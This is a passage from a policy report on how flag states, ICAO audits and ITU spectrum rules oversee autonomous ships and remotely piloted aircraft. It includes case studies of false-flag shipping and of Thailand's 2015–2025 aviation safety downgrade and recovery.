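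Article 94 requires a flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. The state must have its ships surveyed and make sure that each has a qualified master and officers. Another state with clear grounds to believe that it has failed in these duties may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate its own alleged failure and act if appropriate.

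Open registries put the most strain on this arrangement. They accept owners from any country, usually charge little tax and let owners hire crews of any nationality. The three largest registries, those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, are all open and together account for more than two fifths of the world fleet's carrying capacity. A registry earns fees from each ship, and an owner who finds one flag state too strict can move to another. An autonomous ship's certificate lapses when the ship changes flag. The new flag state should be fully satisfied that the ship complies before issuing another, but it makes that judgement itself.

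An open register is not necessarily careless, though. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement among maritime authorities in Europe and Canada, roughly one port inspection in 25 led to a detention in the early 2020s. Its members sort flags into white, grey and black lists based on three years of inspections and detentions. The open registers of Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas have long been on the white list. The black list has consisted mostly of smaller registers, such as those of the Comoros, Togo and Tanzania.

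These lists are good evidence about ordinary ships and weaker evidence about autonomous ones. Inspectors detain ships for faults they can see, such as corroded hulls, broken fire pumps and expired papers. A flag state with few detentions has shown that it can make owners follow detailed rules. Judging whether software will handle a crowded strait safely takes different skills, which a flag state with a clean record may lack.

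### False flags

A fraudulent registry has no government behind it. IMO's ship database listed 587 vessels as flying a false flag in late November 2026, up from 529 in April, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Almost 40 member states had reported misuse of their flags. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, since IMO updates the list only when somebody sends it information.

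Some fraudsters set up convincing websites and pose as a country's official registration office. Others send forged documents to IMO to obtain an identification number, or change a ship's tracking signal to broadcast a false identity, as IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* explains. Even Kyrgyzstan, which has no coast, has warned IMO about ships falsely using its flag, according to The Maritime Executive's *Landlocked Central Asian Kyrgyz Republic Warns IMO of False Flag*.

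Many of these ships carry oil for countries under sanctions. The maritime data company Windward found 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags at the end of March 2026, up from 285 three months earlier, and identified 20 fraudulent registries. Of those tankers, 88% had links to Western sanctions, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*. Falsely flagged ships tend to escape private checks as well as public ones. Of the 529 ships on the list in spring 2026, 356 had no classification society, according to Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*.

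In April 2026 IMO's Legal Committee completed voluntary guidelines to help registers verify documents and check who owns a ship. No binding international framework covers ship registration, according to Port Technology's *IMO adopts guidelines to tackle false flag operations*. European governments have meanwhile detained more of the tankers carrying Russian oil, which the research group CREA says is having an effect (The Maritime Executive, *CREA*). Even so, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reported on 2 December that the number of falsely flagged ships had reached 587.

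The owner of an expensive new autonomous ship has little reason to copy a sanctioned tanker, so these numbers are weak evidence of how such ships will behave. They do show how much port inspectors depend on certificates being genuine. Under Article 110 of UNCLOS, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. A genuine flag normally protects against this. Other states can therefore board a ship with forged papers more easily than one with a genuine flag from a state that neglects its duties.

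### Who checks the flag state

Since 2016 IMO has run compulsory audits of its member states, as ICAO does in aviation. The auditors check whether a state has written the treaties into national law and carries out its duties as a flag, port and coastal state. The state then draws up a plan to correct any shortcomings. In earlier rounds, auditors repeatedly found governments that had not updated their laws to reflect treaty amendments, or that poorly supervised the classification societies working for them.

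An audit can embarrass a government, but IMO cannot fine a state or suspend its right to register ships. Lessons from audits also spread slowly. In May 2026, according to IMO, the Maritime Safety Committee asked a sub-committee to study a summary of lessons from 11 audits completed between 2022 and 2024. Those audits all predate the Code, so they do not show how well a state can assess an autonomous ship.

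IMO checks the certifiers more closely in one field, the structure of bulk carriers and oil tankers, where it audits the rules that classification societies use. At the same May session, the committee approved the results of an audit of 14 organisations. It confirmed that all still complied, but asked one, Indonesia's BKI, for a plan to correct a fault. The Code contains no similar check on how classification societies assess autonomous ships, although they may do much of the certifying.

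Port inspection is the other check. IMO's 2025 procedures leave much less room for "paper compliance", in which the documents are in order but the crew cannot do what they describe, according to Bahamas Maritime Authority's *TA004 IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026). They also explicitly include security in inspections. An inspector normally tests practical knowledge by asking the crew to run a fire drill or lower a lifeboat. If a ship has no crew and the people who know how to run it are in another country, port inspectors will have to test them there, perhaps by video link, or go back to relying on documents.

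### Two readings of human control

Da Luz thinks the Code can make flag-state control real. He sees the danger with a remote master as a "capability gap", in which someone holds responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to exercise it. He finds the remedy in several parts of the Code. The master needs accurate information about the ship and the reasons for the software's proposals, and enough time to act on it. Clear lines of authority should connect the ship, the centre and the company, and the logs should let investigators determine whether anyone could really have intervened.

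This gives Article 94 some practical content. A flag state that follows the Code can show that it still has meaningful control after the master moves ashore, and other governments have a common framework for discussing its decisions. Da Luz cautions that the Code creates no rules on liability, and that its legal weight will depend on how flag states use it in approving ships. His argument works best for a flag state that already wants to exercise control. A flag state that accepts a weak safety case can issue the same certificate, and the port state would have difficulty noticing because much of the evidence is in the centre ashore.

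The international relations scholar Shani Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the same provisions. The Code defines autonomous systems as able to act without human intervention but also requires human oversight and control, so she doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. She also finds it unclear whether a remote operations centre could itself run without people. If it could, humans would no longer be at the core of shipping, where IMO says they are. If it needed people, the ship might not count as autonomous in the sense the Code intends.

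Friedman was working from a draft, and the final text settles some of these points. It applies "autonomous" to processes or equipment under specified conditions, so a navigation system can choose a course by itself while a person supervises it. It defines a remote operator as "a qualified person", which appears to rule out an unstaffed centre where remote operators are needed. Friedman also reads the staffing rules as requiring people on board, but the final version lets a flag state meet the minimum with remote operators alone.

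Her objection is stronger when applied to the whole ship. Under the Code, crew and remote operators responsible for a ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over from its autonomous functions, a provision it explicitly bases on the limits of operating without people. A ship with nobody on board and nobody watching from shore could not meet that provision. IMO's earlier review classed such ships, whose operating systems make the decisions, as the fourth degree of autonomy. The Code lets software make decisions only if a person is standing by, which removes some of the savings that owners might expect from autonomy.

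Friedman also worries about coastal states. The Code deals much more with cyber risks to the ship than with risks from it. An autonomous ship's cameras and sensors might unintentionally gather information about the coast, and the coastal state might then argue that the passage was no longer "innocent" under UNCLOS. She also points out that the convention defines pollution as something people introduce into the sea, so a spill caused by software alone might fall outside the definition. That seems unlikely while a human master remains responsible for the ship, and Friedman accepts that keeping people in charge might help solve the problem.

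Friedman and da Luz disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because da Luz relies on the same oversight rules that Friedman finds contradictory. Neither can yet cite much evidence from practice. Da Luz wants the experience-building phase to test handovers between centres, weak connections, alerts from several ships at once, attempts to override the software under time pressure, and rescues without a crew. He thinks near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than routine voyages, because they show where a master who is formally in command can no longer act.

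## Remotely piloted aircraft at ICAO

An aircraft with no pilot on board needs another country's permission to cross its airspace, whereas a crewless ship can normally pass through another country's territorial sea without permission. Most of ICAO's work on such aircraft has aimed to make that permission easier to get.

The rule is older than ICAO. Governments added it in 1929 to the Paris Convention, the air navigation treaty of the time, and kept it in 1944 as Article 8 of the Chicago Convention. A state can attach terms to the "special authorisation" that Article 8 requires, and each state promises to control pilotless flights so that they do not endanger other civil aircraft. In 1997 a member of the British House of Lords asked what limited the right of owners to fly remote-controlled aircraft in other countries' airspace, and the minister cited Article 8 (Hansard, 1997).

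ICAO reads "pilotless" as "without a pilot on board". The article therefore covers both aircraft that fly themselves and remotely piloted aircraft, which a pilot flies from a station elsewhere. A remotely piloted aircraft, its station and its radio link together form a remotely piloted aircraft system (RPAS).

To fly a cargo aircraft without a pilot on board from Finland to Poland over the Baltic states, an operator has to ask Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland separately for permission. Under ICAO's rules of the air, each request should normally arrive at least seven days before the flight, with details of the aircraft, the pilot, the route, the equipment for avoiding other traffic and the plan for losing the radio link. ICAO's *Authorization* provides a standard form for the request. But for most of ICAO's history, no international standard defined what made such an aircraft airworthy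 or its pilot competent, so each government had to judge the evidence for itself.

In 2010 the ICAO Assembly resolved that states should recognise one another's national certificates until international standards existed. But according to ICAO's rules of the air, states need not treat such certificates as meeting ICAO standards, and Article 8 leaves the decision to the state being overflown.

ICAO cannot remove the need for permission without amending the convention, which requires ratification by two thirds of ICAO's members. Common standards can still make permission routine, because a government that trusts the certificates behind a flight has less to examine and could approve a whole class of flights in advance.

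### A rulebook in instalments

ICAO's Air Navigation Commission approved a study group on unmanned aircraft in 2007, and the group first met in 2008. Its main early product, Circular 328, was published in 2011 and examined how each existing annex would apply to unmanned aircraft. The circular concluded that only remotely piloted aircraft could join international civil aviation in the foreseeable future, and it left fully autonomous aircraft for later. In 2014 the commission replaced the study group with a full expert panel, the Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel.

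The standards came out one subject at a time.

| Adopted | Annex | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Annex 13 | Investigation of accidents involving unmanned aircraft | November 2010 |
| 2012 | Annexes 2 and 7 | Requests for authorisation, basic operating rules, registration | November 2012 |
| March 2018 | Annex 1 | Remote pilot licence | November 2022 |
| March 2021 | Annex 8 | Airworthiness of the aircraft and pilot station | 26 November 2026 |
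| 1 March 2021 | Annex 10, Volume VI | Radio link between pilot and aircraft | 26 November 2026 |
| 18 March 2024 | Annex 6, Part IV | Operators | 26 November 2026 as adopted; postponement to 2030 proposed |

The rules came in this order because an authority cannot certify an operator before it has defined a certified aircraft and a licensed remote pilot. The operator rules also overlapped with the work of many other experts. Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV* reports that about 15 ICAO panels and other expert groups took part in the consultation, which ran to eight rounds between July 2017 and September 2021. The panel agreed its text in August 2022, and the ICAO Council adopted it 19 months later. Part IV took nearly seven years from the first round of consultation to adoption, while ICAO standards usually take about two.

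ICAO wrote the rules in pieces, which left gaps between them. The 2021 radio-link standards require each state to choose an authority to oversee the companies that provide the link "in accordance with Annex 6", but the part of Annex 6 on remotely piloted aircraft did not exist for another three years. A common application date meant that no state would have to apply the airworthiness and link standards before the operator rules were ready.

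The date also gave governments time to prepare. An ICAO standard becomes effective when the period for disapproval has ended and the text is final. It becomes applicable on a separate date, by which states must either comply or have reported a difference under Article 38. *Adoption of Amendment 41 to Annex 6, Part II* (2024), which covers another amendment adopted on the same day as Part IV, set deadlines of 22 July 2024 for governments to disapprove and 28 October to report differences. Part IV became effective on that July date, but its application date was more than two years away. In that time a government had to change its law, find inspectors who understood remote control, and set up procedures to certify a kind of company that did not yet exist.

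### What an operator has to show

ICAO sums up the requirements for an international flight as a certificate of airworthiness, a remote pilot licence and an RPAS operator certificate.

The airworthiness standards cover the aircraft and everything it needs on the ground. When the ICAO Council adopted them in 2021, its president, Salvatore Sciacchitano, called them the foundation for certifying remotely piloted aircraft "and all of their required components", Freight News reported. The main component is the pilot station. An ordinary aeroplane's cockpit is part of the aircraft, but a remote pilot station may be in another country and may serve several aircraft. Approving the station separately from the aircraft makes it easier for one station to hand an aircraft over to another during a flight, as the trade site UAS Vision noted in a report on the study group's early work.

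The operator certificate is modelled on the one airlines hold. ICAO's *Annex 6* (2024) covers the operations manual, maintenance, equipment, the remote crew and limits on their working hours. Annex 19 also contains safety management provisions for these aircraft, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO “agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration”*.

The rules for a lost radio link have no close equivalent in ordinary aviation. They are in ICAO's *Annex 10* (2021), whose sixth volume covers only the C2 link, the command and control connection between the pilot station and the aircraft.

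Suppose a pilot in Lisbon is flying a cargo aircraft by satellite and the signal drops. The system enters a "decision state" for a limited time, which depends on the airspace and would presumably be shorter near a busy airport than over open ocean. If the signal recovers within that time, the flight returns to normal; otherwise, the system declares the link lost. After that, even if the signal comes back, the pilot must take a deliberate step to resume control, so that a weak signal cannot repeatedly switch the aircraft in and out of remote control.

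Other provisions are meant to prevent the loss or to warn of it:

- The pilot sees the quality of the link in real time and receives an alert if it falls below the required level, or if the monitoring system itself fails.
- The company providing the link may not cut it deliberately without the pilot's explicit consent.
- One station may hand the aircraft to another only when the receiving station has confirmed that its own link is good enough.
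- When capacity is short, flight-control commands go first, then urgent messages about avoiding other aircraft, and then conversations with air traffic control.
- The aircraft and the station keep records of link messages for at least 30 days, the same minimum as in the MASS Code.

The volume does not fix the route an aircraft flies after losing its link, which depends on the contingency procedures for that flight.

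It also sets no figures for the quality of the link. The rule is goal-based. Quality must be "commensurate" with safe operation, and the operator and the link company write the figures into a contract. Even an operator that runs its own link needs such an agreement. Much of the technical half of the volume was still missing in the 2021 edition. The chapters on fixed satellite services, on satellite and ground links in the C band, and on self-organised airborne networks contain only the words "To be developed".

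### Flights the rules leave out

Fully autonomous aircraft remain outside the standards, as the 2011 circular intended, because every rule on licences, handovers and lost links is written for aircraft with a remote pilot. Lawyers are still discussing remotely piloted aircraft too. In October 2026 ICAO's Legal Committee agreed that ICAO must keep working on how the Chicago Convention applies to aircraft with no pilot on board, partly to prevent a patchwork of national rules, according to ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026).

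ICAO has not yet concluded that autonomous flight requires an immediate change to the treaty on airlines' liability, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The firm suggests this may be because the treaty makes the carrier liable no matter who or what is flying the aircraft. The treaty gives less guidance on how the carrier, the manufacturer and the software developer should share the cost.

Most small drones fall outside Part IV, which covers only systems certified under ICAO's airworthiness annex. A hobby drone or a light survey drone normally has no such certificate, and national law governs it. Article 8 still applies if the drone crosses a border.

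Part IV is also limited to controlled airspace and controlled aerodromes, where air traffic controllers direct traffic. Elsewhere, pilots often avoid each other by looking out of the window. An aircraft without a pilot on board would need reliable detect-and-avoid equipment to do this.

Over the high seas, no government can grant the special authorisation that Article 8 provides for over land. Autonomy Global's *The Invisible Legal Wall Blocking Drone Operations Over the High Seas* reports a conference talk on this problem by Courtney Freeman and Francisco Castillo, two former lawyers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Freeman said that ICAO's rules of the air and the convention's articles on certificates and licences together leave states with no practical way to authorise most civil drone flights more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. The problem affects flights that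 look domestic, such as a delivery between two Hawaiian islands. Congress has given the FAA a new power to waive its own regulations, but the agency cannot waive the convention.

The legal reading behind this is disputed. Someone from the manufacturer General Atomics told the same meeting that the company had routinely flown remotely piloted aircraft over the high seas until the FAA raised a concern in the early 2020s. One argument is that a flight that leaves US airspace and returns without crossing another country is not international navigation, so only the rules of the air apply, not the rules on certificates. Freeman thought the argument had some merit but said that lawyers at the FAA and ICAO disagreed.

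In September 2025 a commission of the ICAO Assembly supported an interim framework for such flights, ideally by the end of 2026. A delegate with eight years on ICAO's expert panel warned that formal guidance might not arrive until 2027 or 2028, and that flights under it might not begin until 2029 or 2030. Castillo advised companies to ask for one narrow route and build a safety case for it, covering matters such as the radio link, maritime weather and the risk of hitting aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

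### The panel finishes and the date slips

In March 2026 the expert panel approved the last of its standards, on subjects from traffic control to aerodromes. Eugenio Diotalevi, who sits on the panel for the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), gives a critical account of the panel's work in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026). IFATCA's members would have to handle these aircraft alongside ordinary ones.

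The panel's chair accepted that there was a problem only after IFATCA had presented three papers arguing that the packages did not fit together. The panel then checked the drafts against one another and asked Diotalevi to lead a "stress test" of the whole set. The test found mostly minor gaps. But the ICAO secretariat had asked for a tabletop exercise on whether states could apply the rules, and the testers did not examine whether the rules were safe.

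The main technical doubt concerns delay. Commands and replies take time to travel over the link, especially by satellite, so a remote pilot may react to a controller's instruction later than a pilot on board would. In 2025 ICAO began checking whether the present distances between aircraft are large enough to allow for this delay. The results are not yet out, but Diotalevi thinks controllers may have to keep remotely piloted aircraft further from other traffic, particularly near airports. He would regard that as "a major defeat for the entire Panel", because the panel had assumed throughout that controllers would notice no difference between remotely piloted aircraft and others.

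The delay also affects detect-and-avoid. The panel has finished the standards and a manual for this equipment, but has not fully settled how the equipment should work with the link. A warning is of little use if the pilot's response arrives too late, and an aircraft that loses the link has to avoid others by itself. The panel has kept a working group for this question. Another group will work on link performance and on which state is responsible for what, and ICAO has agreed to publish some initial performance figures, especially for the high seas.

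Interception needed its own task force because the crews of a military aircraft and the civil aircraft it intercepts rely heavily on visual signals, and a remotely piloted aircraft has nobody on board to see them. Its detect-and-avoid system might also treat the military aircraft as a collision risk and steer the aircraft away. The panel's amendments add a standard radio phrase, "LOST C2 LINK", and a warning to military pilots that the aircraft may manoeuvre automatically even when its link is down.

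After the panel's approval, the Air Navigation Commission still has to review the material and the ICAO Council has to adopt it. Diotalevi reports that, because this will take time, the commission recommended postponing the application of Part IV from November 2026 to November 2030. The ICAO Council was due to decide on a postponement at its session of 23 March to 2 April 2026. The EU supported the change, which was meant to align Part IV with the remaining standards, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026).

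The same EU paper lists no matching proposal for the airworthiness or radio-link standards. If the ICAO Council accepted the postponement, a manufacturer can now seek a certificate for its aircraft under international standards, but the rules for the company that would fly it are delayed another four years. *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026), Airservices Australia's published list of the country's departures from ICAO rules, describes Part IV from May 2026 as a first edition with one amendment. The postponement was to be Amendment 1, which suggests, but does not prove, that the Council accepted it.

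### How ready governments were

If the EU is any guide, few governments would have been fully ready for Part IV by the original date. In March 2026, eight months before that date, EU officials still expected "extensive review and amendments" to the EU's regulation on air operations. The EU had already decided that its members would not disapprove the amendment, and would notify ICAO if EU law still differed once the standards applied. So without a postponement, the 27 EU countries could have formally met the deadline by reporting that their rules did not comply.

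There is less evidence from other countries. Australia's list covers Part IV, which suggests that its officials have compared their own rules with the new ones. Diotalevi's report does not give the number of states that have put the standards into national law or name any operator certified for international flights. A delay to 2030 would give governments little reason to issue operator certificates early.

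The same spring session of the ICAO Council had a separate item on the difficulties states face with application dates in general, beyond those for remotely piloted aircraft. The EU wanted ICAO to assess earlier how much work is involved, so that it sets more realistic dates.

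## How aviation deals with a state that fails to oversee safety: Thailand

A government asked to admit a foreign remotely piloted aircraft has to decide how far to trust the country that certified it. ICAO has audited how well countries oversee aviation since 1999. It cannot ground an airline because of an audit, but other governments see the results and can refuse flights from a country that does badly. Thailand went through this with ordinary airlines between 2015 and 2025.

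### What the auditors examine

ICAO launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) after accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s. The auditors assess the government authority responsible for airlines and airports, not the companies. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* lists the eight "critical elements" they look for. Five are things a state must have: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a funded regulator, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three are things it must keep doing: certifying companies and people, inspecting them afterwards, and making sure the problems inspectors find get fixed.

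The auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition in use from 2022 to 2024, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. The result is the state's "effective implementation" score:

score (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that satisfies the auditors on 500 of 750 applicable questions scores 66.7%. Every question has the same weight, so a missing manual lowers the score as much as a failure to inspect an airline. To correct for this, ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions most important to operational safety.

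The world average was 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities*, and ICAO (2026) later gave 70.4% in a regional briefing. The target for 2026 is 85%. At the end of 2024, states averaged 78% on aviation legislation but 57% on resolving known safety problems.

ICAO raises a "significant safety concern" when a state lets a company that does not meet the minimum requirements keep using a licence or approval, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. A state can also receive one for failing to answer a formal request for information. A low score alone does not lead to a warning. ICAO stresses that a concern is about the state's oversight and does not necessarily mean that a particular airline is unsafe.

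All member states receive the technical details so that they can take whatever action they think necessary. The public receives less information, but ICAO marks the state on its website and lets anyone compare countries' scores in an online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*.

At the end of 2024, nine concerns were open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe (ICAO, 2025). ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* lists one more from 2025. Zimbabwe had resolved its own by August 2026 (ATC News, *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)*, 2026). If nothing else has changed, about nine are still open. Liberia is on the list although its ship register has a good record in European ports, so a good shipping record may not mean that a state oversees aviation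 well.

### The 2015 warning

ICAO inspected Thailand's Department of Civil Aviation in January 2015 and found 33 significant safety concerns, according to *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017) by the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), which replaced the department as regulator after the inspection. Thai officials admitted that the industry had grown too fast for regulators to keep up, according to CBS News' *Thailand's aviation sector gets downgrade from FAA* (2015).

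Accounts differ on when the warning took effect. Thai Airways gave 13 February, in a statement carried by ch-aviation's *ICAO officially institutes an SSC against Thailand*. A South Korean official gave 20 March in The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety* (2015). The earlier date may refer to a preliminary notice. ICAO put a red flag against Thailand on its public website on 18 June, ninety days after 20 March, so governments had known for about three months before passengers did.

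Some governments acted during that time. By 27 March Japan had blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the South Korean official thought it highly unlikely that his ministry would approve any, The Hindu reported. Neither country stopped existing flights. A freeze on new flights hurts young airlines that are still adding routes far more than established ones. The budget carriers Thai AirAsia X and NokScoot had to cancel flights, as did Asia Atlantic Airlines.

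In June Thai AirAsia X was still flying to Sapporo, but only under a temporary Japanese reprieve due to end in July. Airlines feared that the public red flag would also bring tighter limits from South Korea and China, according to Bangkok Post's *ICAO red flag clips Thailand's wings*. Thai Airways kept its regular foreign routes, but the countries it flew to audited and inspected it more often, in effect doing part of the Thai regulator's job.

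ICAO found the problem, informed governments, published the warning and later checked the fixes, but it imposed none of these limits. Each government chose its own response, and some did more than others.

### The American rating

The longest restriction came from the United States, where the FAA runs its own programme for rating foreign regulators against ICAO's standards. Countries that meet the standards are in Category 1. On 1 December 2015, the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2, explaining that this rating means a country either lacks the necessary laws or has an authority that falls short in areas such as expertise, trained staff or inspection.

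Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US services but cannot add new ones, so a downgrade can have little effect on an airline or shut it out of the US entirely, depending on which services it has at the time. Thai Airways had ended its last US service, from Bangkok to Los Angeles via Seoul, only weeks before Thailand's downgrade, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2*. The downgrade therefore prevented it from restarting US services. Srisamran and Kantaumong (2015), in *FAA has downgraded Thailand's aviation safety rating to Category 2*, expected only a limited effect on Thai aviation.

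### Rebuilding the regulator

On 1 October 2015 the Thai government broke up the old department. CAAT became a separate agency with regulatory powers. One new body took over airports, and another took over accident investigation and search and rescue. A subsidiary of the British regulator supplied experts, and French officials helped to train inspectors. Japan's aviation bureau, which had blocked Thai flights in 2015, helped with audit technique in 2016.

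CAAT then made every Thai airline that wanted to fly abroad apply for its operating certificate again. Recertification began in September 2016, and Bangkok Airways was the first to pass, in February 2017. From 1 September 2017, any airline without a new certificate had to stop its international flights.

Only nine airlines had one by that date, and CAAT (2017) counted 11 in October. These counts are the clearest measure of the harm to the industry, since every other Thai carrier could fly only domestic routes until it passed. The broadest restriction therefore came from Thailand's own regulator. Foreign governments had mostly stopped Thai airlines from growing, whereas CAAT took away routes they already had.

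ICAO's inspectors returned from 20 to 27 September 2017 and checked only the 33 concerns and 35 related findings. ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October. Thailand's overall score at that point was 41.11%, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025), so it was still failing more than half of the questions.

| Date | Event | Thailand's score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Audit of the old department | 33.53% |
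| September 2017 | ICAO checks the repairs to the 33 concerns | 41.11% |
| May 2019 | ICAO checks most of the remaining findings | 65.83% |
| January 2022 | ICAO changes its list of questions | 61.60% |
| August–September 2025 | Full audit | 88.03% |

The fall in 2022 came entirely from the new questions, so small differences between years or countries are hard to interpret. The 26-point jump in 2025 also needs careful interpretation. CAAT's *Thailand's Experience in Preparing for and Undergoing the ICAO USOAP CMA Audit* (2026) describes mock interviews, a command centre for the auditors' requests and a folder of evidence, with translations, for each question. Good filing probably explains some of the gain, but auditors also check whether officials apply the rules, and producing inspection records on request shows that the regulator has at least kept them.

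The FAA took far longer than ICAO to reverse its assessment of Thailand. It began a reassessment in November 2024, made 36 findings and completed its work in March 2025, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). CAAT dates the announcement of Thailand's return to Category 1 to 22 April. ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025) gives 23 April and notes that no airline was then flying between Thailand and the United States, which may partly explain the delay.

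Seven and a half years after ICAO lifted its flag, Thailand's transport minister told the cabinet that the upgrade would also let Thai airlines add flights to South Korea and Japan, which he said follow the American assessment (Thailand's Public Relations Department, *Thailand's Aviation Safety Standard Status Has Been Upgraded*). If he was right, one foreign regulator's assessment had limited Thai airlines in third countries long after ICAO was satisfied.

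### Where the pressure is weak

The audit results suggest that the system helps, though not everywhere or permanently. Across 159 states, the mean score rose from 62.5% to 68.7% between 2014 and 2024. When ICAO compared states' latest results with their previous ones, it found 50 cases of improvement, averaging about 21 points, and 39 of decline, averaging about 15. Fatal accidents have fallen substantially since 1999, but ICAO attributes part of this to better technology, and there is no comparison group of unaudited countries that could separate the effect of the audits from that of technology.

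Audits are also infrequent. ICAO carried out 15 in 2025, and at that rate it would need about 13 years to visit every member once. States postponed seven activities that year, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). In the same publication, the programme's new head said there was a need to explore time limits on old results. Until ICAO sets such limits, a government may be relying on a decade-old score.

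Losing access to foreign airports is a much greater threat to a country with a large tourist trade, such as Thailand, than to one whose airlines hardly fly abroad. In March 2026 the nine Pacific island states with scores in ICAO's regional briefing ranged from 4% for the Cook Islands to 47% for Samoa, and Tuvalu and Kiribati had never been audited. Weak pressure is only part of the problem there, because a country with a few thousand inhabitants may be unable to staff a full aviation authority even if it wants to. Some small countries share inspectors through a regional organisation.

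A country can tolerate exclusion for a long time. Kyrgyz airlines were on the European Union's list of banned airlines from its first edition in 2006 until June 2026 (ch-aviation, *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria*, 2026). The EU removed them after the Kyrgyz regulator suspended the certificates of five carriers, leaving seven. The EU now bans 154 airlines, 126 of them because of poor oversight in 16 countries (The Brussels Times, *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*).

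Bans can also serve political ends, or appear to. When the FAA (2019) put Venezuela in Category 2, it announced that "the Venezuelan regime" did not comply with ICAO standards. The United States had stopped recognising Nicolás Maduro as president earlier that year. The wording made the finding easier for Maduro's government to dismiss, though it does not make the finding wrong. ICAO's audits are harder to dismiss as political because ICAO asks every state the same questions.

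A large country can respond to a downgrade with measures of its own. After the FAA downgraded India in 2014, India imposed extra checks on US-registered aircraft, according to NBAA (2015), the American business aviation association. The timing suggests retaliation, though NBAA does not call it that. The FAA restored India's rating in April 2015, after little more than a year, while Thailand waited more than nine years. The two cases may have differed in how serious the faults were, so this does not prove that India's size got it a quicker review.

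Russia is the hardest case. It had an open safety concern at the end of 2024, and the EU bans 22 airlines certified there. AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked* reported that Russia also failed to regain the seat it lost on ICAO's Council in 2022. Other governments can keep Russian aircraft out of their own airspace, but nobody outside Russia can ground them, so Russian airlines can still fly within the world's largest country and to any state that admits them.

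### Would drone operators feel the same pressure?

A government has more legal power over remotely piloted aircraft than Japan had over Thai AirAsia X, because under Article 8 it need only withhold its authorisation and is not required to give reasons.

Commercial pressure is much weaker for drones, however. Thailand rebuilt its regulator while airlines were cancelling flights that people had booked. A country whose companies run no cross-border drone services loses nothing visible when its neighbours refuse to allow such flights, so its government has little reason to pay for inspectors who understand radio links. The pressure could grow if cargo companies came to depend on these flights, but they would first need permission to start them.

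For the next few years, international safety oversight will probably affect drone operators mainly through the reputation of ordinary aviation in their country. Thai Airways insisted that it met international standards but still had to accept extra inspections because of its regulator. A careful drone company could face the same problem, and might find it even harder to show that it is safe, because a foreign inspector checking its aircraft on the ground would have no pilot to question.

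A good audit score would help such a company more than it should. ICAO bases its audit questions on its standards. If the operator rules for remotely piloted aircraft do not apply until 2030, auditors have little apart from safety management rules to test those operators against before then. A score of 88% shows that a state can license airline pilots and inspect airliners, but not that its officials can judge a plan for losing the radio link. Any state the aircraft flies over will have to assess that for itself.

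## The ITU: radio frequencies for drones and a driving test for AI

Uncrewed aircraft need radio links, but ICAO has no power to allocate the frequencies. Governments do that at the ITU's world radio conferences, whose decisions bind all member states. They first put links for uncrewed aircraft on a conference agenda in 2007 and have still not finished the work. In 2019 the ITU also began work on road vehicles through a voluntary expert group that hoped to define the minimum performance of an AI driver. The group closed in 2022 after producing three reports.

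### Frequencies for the control link

ITU rules favour the radio uses, or "services", that carry aviation safety messages. Article 40 of the ITU Constitution gives priority to communications about safety of life, and rule 4.10 of the Radio Regulations calls for special measures to keep safety services free from interference. The aviation service therefore normally has priority when two users want the same frequency.

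In 2009 ITU experts estimated how much radio spectrum remotely piloted aircraft would need by about 2030. Guillaume Novella, a French civil aviation official, reports their estimate in *Activities of the ITU-R Radiocommunication sectors since WRC-23* (2025) as up to 34 megahertz (MHz) for links from ground stations and 56 MHz for satellite links. A ground station can reach an aircraft only within radio line of sight, which is a few hundred kilometres at cruising height, so an aircraft crossing an ocean needs a satellite link.

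The 2012 conference opened the band from 5,030 to 5,091 MHz to control links of both kinds. Aviation already held this band for a microwave landing system that few airports had installed. The band is only 61 MHz wide, less than the 90 MHz in the estimate, and no satellite was using it in early 2023, according to ICAO's *Fixed Satellite Service allocations for RPAS C2 Links* (2023). Some older satellites carried aviation safety messages at lower frequencies, but they had too little capacity for the number of drones the experts expected.

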